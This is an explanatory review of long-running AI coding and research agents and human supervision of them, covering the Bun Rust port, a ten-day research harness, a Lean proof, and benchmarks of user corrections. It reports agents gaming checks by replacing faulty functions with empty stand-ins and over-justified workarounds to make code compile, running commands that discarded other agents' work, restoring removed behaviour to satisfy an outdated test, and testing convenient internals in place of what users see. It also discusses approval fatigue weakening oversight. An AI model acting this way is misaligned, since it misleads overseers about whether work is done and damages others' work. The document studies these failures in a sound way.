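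None of the translated code worked at first. After agents reorganised it into about 100 packages, the compiler reported some 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped by file and divided among the agents. Once the program compiled, the agents worked on commands that crashed, then on tests that failed. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

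The 11-day project ran as a very large number of short jobs because no agent had to remember how far it had got. The compiler and the tests produced a new list of remaining work whenever the harness ran them, the guide contained the decisions that applied everywhere, and each Zig file showed what its Rust version had to do.

Sumner used Bun's test suite to judge whether the port was correct. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the port into the main project after they had all passed on six platforms.

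### Where the engineer stepped in

Sumner made the main design decisions before the translation began. The agents would port everything at once, and the Rust code would follow the Zig code as closely as possible, leaving improvements for later. After that, Sumner mostly watched the agents' output. When something went wrong, Sumner's policy was to change the instructions that had produced the bad code rather than fix the code by hand.

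The first problem appeared two minutes into the full translation. Many agents were sharing one folder, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded changes other agents were still making. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the project.

Later, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours. The tests might have exposed the empty functions eventually, but by then other agents could have built on them.

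Some of the tests fill the disk or start 10,000 processes, and they crashed the machine several times even after Sumner had limited their memory and processor time.

The reviewing agents caught errors before the merge. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust released the same block immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible. Catching such errors seems at odds with the near-chance reviews that Cuadron and Gupta measured. However, Bun's reviewers could compare each translated file with a working original, and the project didn't depend on their verdicts because the test suite checked the code afterwards. Sumner also doesn't report how often the reviewers objected to correct code.

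### What the tests missed, and what happened next

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list inside an internal check. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the whole check out of the version that users get, so the program worked in developers' tests and failed after release.

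Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent used 64 as a placeholder for the size of a block of memory and left a comment that the proper value would be set in a later phase, but nobody set it. The placeholder lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Because the program compiled and passed its tests, the task never got onto anyone's list, despite the comment.

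At Anthropic's list prices, the port cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. His employer sells the model, but the resulting program is public and people outside the company have used it. Prisma, a database company, had found that Bun's pool of database connections stopped working after a server was paused and resumed. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled this perfectly. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 17. In July, the software developer Simon Willison found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet in a copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

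The first stable release came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists release dates that Sumner had announced and missed, beginning with July 7. The release also contained a great deal of new work, so the delay doesn't show that the port was bad. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the release notes, reports that the new version fixed more than 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace. The 11 days cover only the time until the tests passed. Before the release, the team also put the code through 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous testing with random inputs.

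### Ten days on one experiment

Research lacks the file-by-file original that a software port has, even when the aim is to repeat a published result. The position paper by Nijkamp and colleagues, which argues that the harness is what keeps an agent going, reports a ten-day test on this kind of research.

The result concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. To save time, engineers can let an older copy of the model produce attempts while the current one trains, so the attempts are somewhat out of date. The published study had found that training collapses if the attempts are too old, and that correcting for the difference between the two copies prevents this. The agent had to show both effects with a small model and a large one, on shared computers and within 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. A person checked on the agent once a day.

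Nijkamp and colleagues derive seven bottlenecks from such a job and build one group of mechanisms for each.

| Bottleneck | Why a long job runs into it | What the harness does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | The person is away most of the time | A clock starts the agent, which reads the person's earlier decisions and continues |
| Horizon | No context window holds the whole job | Each level of the system reads a short summary of the level below |
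| State | Every process ends before the job does | Agents keep plans and results in files and read them in a fixed order on restarting |
| Resilience | Over several days, every component fails at least once | Each level has a monitor one level up that can trigger a restart |
| Delegation | One process can't do all the work | Each worker gets a written brief and must return evidence |
| Correctness | Nobody checks every step, and summaries can leave out signs of a mistake | The agent sets success criteria and stopping rules before each experiment |
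| Cost | The best model is too expensive to use throughout | Cheaper models try first, and a stronger one takes over after two failures |

The system has seven levels, from single tool calls that take seconds to the overall goal, which takes a week or more. The driver, a session with the most capable model, is in the middle. At each cycle, or tick, the driver reads its files, applies the stopping rules, decides what to do next and gives jobs to workers. It then saves the new state, sets the time of its next tick and ends. The harness won't let it end before it has saved the state. The driver may read at most 40 lines of any log or program, so workers have to summarise the rest.

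The ten-day run included 211 ticks, 47 context resets, 438 worker sessions and about 40 experiments. Training without the correction collapsed at both model sizes, and training with it remained stable, as in the original study. Nijkamp and colleagues say that the agent kept track of the project through every reset. They didn't repeat the job without the files, so the run can't show how many of the mechanisms were necessary. It does show that a model with fixed weights and a limited context window can keep a project going for ten days.

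The project's clearest example of direction came from a model, the driver. Training the large model on a single machine took 958 seconds per step, and three workers had failed to find out why. The driver listed six possible causes in order of likelihood, with a prediction for each, then sent one worker new instructions every 30 minutes. The worker reduced the time to 180 seconds per step within a single session.

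A different model session acted as reviewer and saw only the plan and the evidence, not the conversation behind them. In 30 reviews it made seven critical findings. One concerned the tasks the agent had designed to compare the full method with a control. A model could pass some of them without solving them, so the agent rebuilt the set.

The files also changed how the agents worked. A worker once ended its session while the job it was watching was still running, which could leave a machine idle until the next tick. The driver added a rule against this to every brief. After it happened again, the harness began blocking workers from ending too early, and the problem didn't return.

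### What the agent asked the person

The agent escalated 25 matters to the person in charge, or about five every two days. Under the harness's rules, a problem went first to a routine worker, then to the driver, then to a stronger model, and reached the person only if it belonged to a listed class of decisions. The project's records show nine decisions that only the person could make.

Nijkamp and colleagues don't itemise the 25 escalations or say which decisions were on the list, so it's unclear how much the person contributed. Giving permission to use another machine would have taken the person a minute and required no knowledge of the research, whereas pointing out that an experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations might have saved the project. The published examples of scientific judgement all come from the driver or the reviewer, which suggests that the models supplied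 much of it, but the researchers chose these examples to illustrate their architecture.

The agent's goal stayed the same throughout the project, although its plans changed a great deal. It moved to a second training framework and redesigned the environment for the final comparison four times. Knowing the expected answer helped the agent recognise a broken experiment, but it also created a risk that the agent would stop redesigning the experiment once the result looked right. Fixing the success criteria in advance reduces that risk but can't remove it if the environment can still be changed.

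### A proof that a computer can check

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had spent 11 days rewriting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents worked from a version of it. The finished Lean proof has about 13 million lines.

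Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed the result with another program. The post adds that the work contributes essentially nothing new to mathematics, because it follows the existing literature.

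Memory was the main obstacle in the early attempts. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each statement separately and links it to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could then look up which statements still needed a proof instead of reconstructing the project's state from a conversation.

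The agents also had to write nearly 30,000 intermediate statements, some of which were false. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but agents could have wasted days looking for one, so they usually had other agents check that a statement was true before they started on it. Their forecasts of how long the work would take were less reliable. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

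In a later run, 1,000 agents, all using an early Claude Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again in only 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that no researcher steered this run and that the agents worked without Prove2Me. They tracked tasks and kept notes in an ordinary shared database, and one lead agent assigned work to the other 999.

The researchers, however, gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), along with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof. The second run therefore shows that agents can carry out a plan of this size without a person, but gives less evidence about whether they could have made the plan.

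### Fixed and moving targets

All these projects had a fixed target. If an agent porting Bun didn't know what the program should do with a damaged file, it could read the Zig code or run the old program. It didn't need to ask anyone, and the answer would be the same the next day. A test that the port passed on the third day was still valid on the eleventh.

The checks differed in strength. Lean checks every step of a proof, so people only need to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. Bun's tests cover a huge number of cases but missed at least 19 regressions. The training experiment had the weakest check, because its results vary from run to run and a similar outcome can have more than one cause.

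Other successful ports also had a fixed target. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays an account from a meeting of software developers about a group that copied the behaviour of a compiler for the old business language COBOL, producing 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. Fowler notes that good regression tests are valuable for such work. Some of Bun's new features have fixed targets too. Its type checker, described by Sumner (2026) in *Bun v1.4.3*, is a port of an existing one and passes all of that program's conformance tests.

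The rowing club's treasurer had no earlier program for the agent to copy, but could have worked out last month's list by hand and asked the agent to match it. That would have exposed the mistake about juniors' fees, but it would not have settled whether to send emails. Any test for the emails would have become wrong when the committee changed its mind, and unless someone withdrew it, the agent might have restored the emails to make the test pass. In BOBA-Bench, an outdated test led Fable 5 to put back a colon that the user had asked it to remove.

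These projects refute the narrow claim that limited memory rules out work lasting many days. Each project outlasted any single context, and the agents recovered what they needed from files, tests or a database. The projects don't refute the strong reading of the argument, because that would take a success on a specification that really changed, and none of them provides one.

Bun's requirements have been changing again since the port, as users report faults and ask for features. Piirainen counted 15,800 saved changes from the project's bot in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 proposed changes still awaiting a decision. Agents can evidently produce many changes to a project whose requirements keep changing, but deciding which ones to accept is slower and adds to the strain on supervisors.

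### Crashes, long waits and old prices

Many office jobs involve only a few hours of work but take an agent weeks, because it spends most of that time waiting for people. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. When stock of a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier and asks a manager to approve the price. The approval might take two days and the delivery another three weeks. Meanwhile the agent's server may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

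Durable execution is a way of programming that lets an agent recover from failures such as crashes. The runtime, the software that runs the agent, records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning but skips the steps already recorded.

Suppose a supplier quotes $4.00 per part, and the server restarts while the manager is considering the price. The program starts again, and when it reaches the request for quotes, the runtime returns the recorded $4.00 instead of contacting the suppliers. It also returns the model's recorded choice of supplier, since a second call to the model might produce a different one. The program then goes back to waiting for the manager. Nothing needs to run until the manager replies, and the reply restarts the program.

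As morling.dev explains, skipping finished steps prevents a restarted program from repeating actions that have already succeeded. But if the server fails after the supplier receives an order and before the runtime records it, the restarted program will send the order again. Programmers usually give each order a unique number so that the supplier's system can recognise the duplicate.

An accurate record can also go out of date. Prakash's article lists changes in the world during a wait as one of the problems in a section headed "Durable is not the same as correct". If the manager approves the order after two days, the runtime will still return a price of $4.00, even if the supplier now charges $4.60. An agent can show temporal blindness here, since nothing in the record shows that the price has expired. The agent should ask for the current price just before it orders, and go back to the manager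 if the price has risen. It should also check the stock again, because somebody may have found more of the parts in another warehouse.

A programmer can write rules for easily foreseen changes, such as treating every quote as expired after a day. Nijkamp and colleagues raise a related criticism of durable execution, which outlasts the process but has no way to determine what to keep. In their own harness, a restarted driver reads a short description of the present state, then the person's standing decisions and the plan, instead of replaying old steps. That makes outdated details easier to leave behind, but only if the driver has kept the description accurate.

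The manager's reply can change the job as well as approve it. Suppose it reads, "Fine, but order half, because we are replacing that machine in the spring." The quotes in the record may no longer apply, since suppliers often charge more per part for smaller orders. The rule for reordering when stock runs low will also become wrong in the spring, although the manager didn't mention it. Checking prices again would solve the first problem, but to solve the second, the agent has to understand what the reply implies for later orders or ask the manager.

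## How much a person's requests and corrections help: FeatureLoop

Besides supplying information, as the manager did by halving the order, a person can help an agent by handing over a large job in smaller parts or by reporting what is wrong with the work so far. Feng and colleagues measured how much both of these help with FeatureLoop, a benchmark in which agents must meet the same final requirements under different conditions.

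### The same job under three conditions

FeatureLoop has 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. In each task, the agent adds features to an existing program, and the goal draws on at least two requests that people had posted publicly. Feng and colleagues divided each task into two to eight stages, and 33 of the tasks have only two. AI agents wrote the tests and, separately, a reference solution, and people then reviewed both.

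The three conditions are:

- **All at once.** The agent gets every requirement in the opening message and works in a single session.
- **In stages.** The agent gets one request, works on it, and then gets the next.
- **In stages with corrections.** After each response, software tests everything the user has requested so far. If something fails, the agent gets a message about it, with up to two attempts at a repair before the next request.

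Twelve models, all released or updated between July and September 2026, attempted each task once under each condition, for a total of 2,196 runs. They all used Claude Code as the harness. In the staged conditions, they kept the same conversation and project files throughout.

One task combines five public requests about the drawing program Excalidraw into six stages. In the first stage, the user asks for a "Grow" menu that appears when someone selects a shape. In the second, the menu must create another shape and an arrow connecting the two. In the third, the arrow must follow and reroute when someone drags either shape. In the fourth, the user wants to change a shape's type without losing its text or arrows. The last two stages add blurring and a way to cut content to a shape's outline.

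If the agent's arrow connects to only one of the shapes, the agent gets a correction, because the user has already asked for an arrow that connects both. But dragging first comes up in a new request, and the agent gets a correction about it only if the arrow still stays put after that request.

Hy4-Preview, also one of the tested models, writes the corrections based on the test results. Each message describes at most two problems in terms of what a user could see, and never mentions the tests or the reference solution. If two repairs fail, the agent still receives the next request, and the fault counts against every later stage until the agent fixes it.

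### What staging and corrections added

Agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got everything at once, 51.6% in stages, and 64.1% in stages with corrections. The table shows five of the models. Its last three columns come from the runs with corrections.

| Model | All at once | In stages | With corrections | Corrections per task | Failed stages recovered | Working requirements that later broke |
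| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 2.00 | 12.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 1.89 | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 1.87 | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 2.82 | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 4.03 | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 2.35 | 15.4% | 11.4% |

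Guidance closed much of the gap between models. Kimi K3 was 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra when both got all the requirements at once, but less than two points behind when they got them in stages, with corrections. Corrections made little measurable difference for Astra. With corrections, it completed five tasks that it had failed without them and failed three that it had completed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

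Hy3 received the most corrections and still had the lowest success rate. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks based on real sessions, also reports that models that needed more correction did worse. A weaker agent gives its user more to correct, so these results don't show that corrections do harm.

Each condition was a separate run, so luck accounts for part of the differences. In 119 cases, a model failed a task given in stages but completed it when corrections were available. In 57 of those, the software never sent a correction, so the agent just did better the second time. Conversely, in 66 cases a model completed a task without corrections but received at least one in the other run, where it failed 28 times. The 57 and the 66 roughly cancel out, so the overall gain of 12 points is probably a fair estimate of what the corrections added.

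On average, the agent received 2.27 new requests and 2.35 corrections per task after the opening message. About half of the runs needed no correction, and all of those succeeded. The other 363 runs averaged almost five corrections, and 100 of them succeeded.

Staging alone raised the average number of tokens per run by 75%, from 6.9 million to 12.1 million. Allowing corrections raised it by a further 47.2%, to 17.8 million.

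Some of the 11-point gain from staging may come from extra work rather than from smaller portions. An agent that gets everything at once works until it decides that it has finished, and nobody prompts it again. In stages, each new request brings the agent back to the same code with another chance to notice earlier mistakes. GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many tokens in stages as with everything at once. But Grok 4.6 used only 19% more, and its success rate rose by the same 9.8 points. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to give agents all the requirements at once and then tell them to recheck their work once for each remaining stage.

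### Why most failed stages stayed broken

Agents recovered from only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%) within two corrections. One correction was enough in 95 of these cases, and the other 18 needed a second.

This rate understates how much corrections helped. A stage recovers only if everything requested so far works, so one persistent fault in the Excalidraw task can count as five or six failures. The nine TypeScript tasks, which include Excalidraw, produced almost half of the failed stages, and agents recovered from just 4% of those, compared with 26% in the other tasks. Each message also reports at most two problems, so an agent may never be told about a third.

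Even so, agents often failed to fix a problem that the user had described. In a task about Socket.IO, a library for live communication between browsers and servers, the program was supposed to return a process's identifier. GPT-6 Astra's program instead returned an object representing the process. Two corrections didn't fix this, although eight of the other 11 models completed the task.

Later work also undid earlier successes. Of 642 working requirements that the software retested at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) failed. In NextChat, a chat program, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a correction, but in the second stage it introduced an error that stopped the program from reading messages. It added features for four more stages without removing the error and finished with one of six requirements working.

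Feng and colleagues reviewed the 263 failed runs that included corrections. In 75.3% of them, the agent had not tested what the user would do. It had either skipped the relevant check or tested something more convenient, such as an internal function. For example, one agent's new code for merging data passed the agent's own test, but the running program still used the old code. In the rowing club's case, the agent might test the function that calculates fees while the command that prints the list uses a different one.

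Skipping these checks probably causes many failures, but the review covered only failed runs. If agents also skip them in most successful runs, the omission explains less than the figure suggests.

### What the simulated user knows

After every response, the user who gives corrections in FeatureLoop checks everything requested so far and the program's original functions, whereas a real user may try only the newest feature. In BOBA-Bench, even a bare message that verification had failed helped agents, but that message also came from tests that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

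In other respects a person could do better than FeatureLoop's user, who can't explain the cause of a fault, send a third correction, or decide that a troublesome feature isn't worth having. A programmer might do any of these. A person who can judge only what appears on the screen would therefore probably produce less than the 12-point gain, but an expert who reads the code could produce more.

FeatureLoop adds requirements but never removes them, so the experiment also can't show how well agents respond to a message like the treasurer's instruction to drop the emails.

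A larger limitation for the question of human direction is that the agent eventually gets the same information under all three conditions, so FeatureLoop compares ways of delivering the requirements but doesn't measure the value of having them. Feng and colleagues judged that 85 of the 147 requirements introduced after the opening stage either took a new direction or depended on information the agent didn't yet have. Across 956 cases, there was only one in which an agent had met such a requirement before the user asked for it. Without someone to state these requirements, agents would have had almost no chance of completing the tasks that contain them.

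### When talking to a user makes results worse

Contrary to FeatureLoop's result, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse when a user revealed the requirements gradually. It takes 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and gives a simulated user the full description of each. The user starts with a short, vague request, reads the agent's plan and code, and reveals further requirements one at a time. The final tests are those of the original task.

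Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full description from the start and 26.7% when it had to work with the user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.7%. Most of the models also took about three or four times as many steps when working with the user.

In one task, the user wants a networking library to carry several independent streams of data over one connection, and tells the agent to use its judgement about the internal design. After the agent writes a plan and a first version, the user replies that the configuration is wrong and specifies the exact fields it should have. Later messages do the same for the program's statistics and for the command that opens a stream. The user phrases these messages as corrections, but most of them give details the agent hadn't been told, so the agent has to replace choices it had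 to make without them. In FeatureLoop, by contrast, a later request usually adds to what the agent has already built.

Rework of this kind may explain some of the difference between the two benchmarks, but probably not most of it. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a more accommodating user, who tended to give the requirements all at once. With this user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each completed 29.3% of the tasks, four to seven points more than with the demanding user but still about 20 points below their results with the full written description. The remaining gap may have arisen because the simulated user left out or reworded details that the tests required, or approved unfinished work.

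The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons for failure. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes, and another third were for requirements the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented, a form of the loss that Yan and colleagues measured. About 12% were for requirements the user had never mentioned. This can't happen in FeatureLoop, because its software tests for each later requirement and requests whatever is missing. In SWE-Interact, the agent can also end the conversation too soon. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could ask for the rest.

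When GPT-5.5 played the simulated user instead of Claude Opus 4.7, it inspected the agent's files four to five times as often. Opus 4.8, as the agent, completed 30.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 as the user and 22.7% with Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5's results as the agent hardly changed. Each run had only 75 tasks, so the improvement for Opus 4.8 could be due to chance.

Together, the two benchmarks suggest that a person helps most by passing on every requirement and checking whether the agent has met it. Each of these steps is guaranteed in FeatureLoop but not in SWE-Interact.

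### What real users do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of records of developers working with coding agents on public projects. The first version came out in April 2026. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, who had installed a tool that saves their conversations alongside their code.

In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns. They usually waited until the agent had finished before objecting, and interrupted it in only 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

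Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if the user reports a fault, rejects the work, supplies missing context or changes the requirements. In FeatureLoop's terms, pushback includes both new requests and corrections, so it does not show that agents got half of their work wrong. A small language model applied the labels, and it agreed with human judgement on 79% of a test sample when it only had to tell pushback from other messages.

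Baumann and colleagues found that users mainly changed their goals in only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and made precise corrections, as the demanding user in SWE-Interact does. FeatureLoop's fixed goal is therefore fairly realistic for whole sessions. But each session was labelled by its main pattern, so these figures would not reflect a single cancelled requirement, like the club's emails.

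Developers saved 59.4% of the code that agents wrote to their projects and deleted most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the April version of the dataset, but by September the dataset had more than tripled in size and included a wider range of agents, so agents may not have improved by that much.

Agents cost a median of $0.92 per 100 saved lines when people and agents both wrote code, and $2.71 when the agent wrote more than 99% of it. This difference seems to favour close collaboration, but the 100 lines include those that people wrote, and the cost leaves out people's time. A session in which the developer writes half of the code will therefore look cheap even if the agent contributes little. Developers also choose when to delegate everything, so the two groups of sessions may contain different kinds of work.

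About 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the company that makes the recording tool, and sessions in which the developer abandoned all the agent's work may be missing. Nobody assigned users to give more or less feedback, so the data show how much people intervene but not how much this improves the result.

Directing an agent also takes effort that benchmarks with simulated users don't measure. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an observational study, developers who divided an issue into parts for the agent wrote an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for those who handed over the whole issue. Dividing the work let them catch mistakes earlier. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38% of the developers studied said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

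### Questions that agents don't ask

The value of the information itself is easier to measure by removing some of it, as *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did with 500 reports of real software problems. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a summary too vague to solve the problem from. The agents then worked with the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

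Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at using the answers, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The improvement was statistically significant for all six models, but none did as well as with the full report.

In this experiment, the prompt told the agents that the user had hidden details and that they should ask about them. A second experiment gave the agent either a full report or a vague summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt said only to ask if something was unclear, Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and Sonnet 3.5 on 81%. With a stronger prompt, which said that success depended on having all the details, Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 18% of the summaries and asked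 needless questions on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any prompt. With the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 asked questions almost every time, including on 93% of the full reports.

The number of questions mattered less than their content. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, averaged six questions per task and Sonnet 4 averaged four, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 usually looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about internal details of the program that the user didn't know.

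These results probably overstate how much asking helps in ordinary work. The summaries leave out more than most real reports do, and the simulated user answers promptly and accurately whenever the report contains the answer. The models are also old, but newer ones still seem to ask too little. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests newer models such as GPT-5.5, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. The low rate of questions in *SWE-chat* is consistent with this, although many of those turns will have needed no question.

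A harness can take some of the decision away from the model. In *SWE-Clar*, the instructions require the agent to ask about critical details, such as how people will start the finished program. *CONTRA* is more selective. It drafts possible questions, has the model write programs for different answers, and keeps a question only if those programs behave differently. This method found the right questions more reliably than the methods it was compared with on all four agents tested.

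For the rowing club, the agent could write one program that lists members as soon as a payment is late and another that waits thirty days. If the two programs print different names, the agent should ask the treasurer what "not paid" means. The method works only if the agent thinks of both readings and somebody knows the answer when it asks. On Tuesday morning, the treasurer would have confirmed that the club wanted email reminders, because the committee hadn't yet objected.

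## Whether people can keep supervising agents

People who check agents' work get tired and have other work to do, unlike the software that did the checking in FeatureLoop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people can't supervise agents reliably under present arrangements, and that supervising makes them worse at it.

### Why a supervisor's presence isn't enough

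To judge whether an agent should take an action, a supervisor needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has done so far and what the action will change. That information is spread across the agent's plans, reasoning, tool calls and results, which accumulate faster than anyone can read them. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues also point to two well-known biases. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

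Repeated requests for permission make this worse because people get used to approving them, which engineers call approval fatigue. Suppose the rowing club's treasurer has approved forty requests to open files and run the program, all harmless. The forty-first is a request to email every member who owes money. It looks like the others, and by now the treasurer expects to click "yes".

People also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption is unreliable when the agent has written the tests, as the silent misses in BOBA-Bench showed.

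The evidence that skill fades with disuse comes mostly from outside software. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Another study recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. That shows less effort during the task but doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability.

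People in both studies used AI to do a task rather than supervising an agent that did it. The findings could plausibly extend to supervisors, since a developer who approves code all day writes less of it, although a reviewer still reads code.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may train models on it. If tired people approve whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary, training will reward such summaries, which are harder to question. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this effect.

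Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because supervising an agent means authorising an action in the middle of a plan rather than judging a page. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough to keep up with the models.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

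Monitoring an automatic system and taking over when it fails are both harder than they look. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills and knowledge that fade without use, and operators need them when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who steps in during an emergency doesn't have time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

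Bainbridge also asked what standard a person could use to check a computer installed because it made better decisions than people. The person can't follow every decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

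Not all of this applies to agents. A coding agent can wait two days for an answer, but an aircraft in flight can't stop while the pilot reads the manual. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns people who see too few signals, so it would apply to someone watching a long run in case something goes wrong. It wouldn't directly apply to someone who answers a request every few minutes, whose approval fatigue would come from too many signals.

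The point about skill applies better to agents. A developer who has to fix a failing program that agents wrote is in much the same position as an operator who takes over a failing plant. Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Likewise, most people who supervise coding agents today learned to program without them.

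### More code for each reviewer

The best record of how growing output affects supervisors comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

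The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
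| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The totals suggest that reviewers individually did about as much careful review as before, even though the percentages fell. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and the number that got a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Most of the additional pull requests got no written comment from a person. Approvals without comment roughly doubled for the median reviewer, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

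A shortage of time could explain this at least as well as fatigue. People may also read carefully and approve without comment, particularly if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the small faults.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and they do not show whether anyone still understands the code. The company also put no limits on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see worse results.

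Anthropic has studied the same problem among its own staff. In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. Staff responded by building tools to manage the agents, an activity Fortin calls "meta-work".

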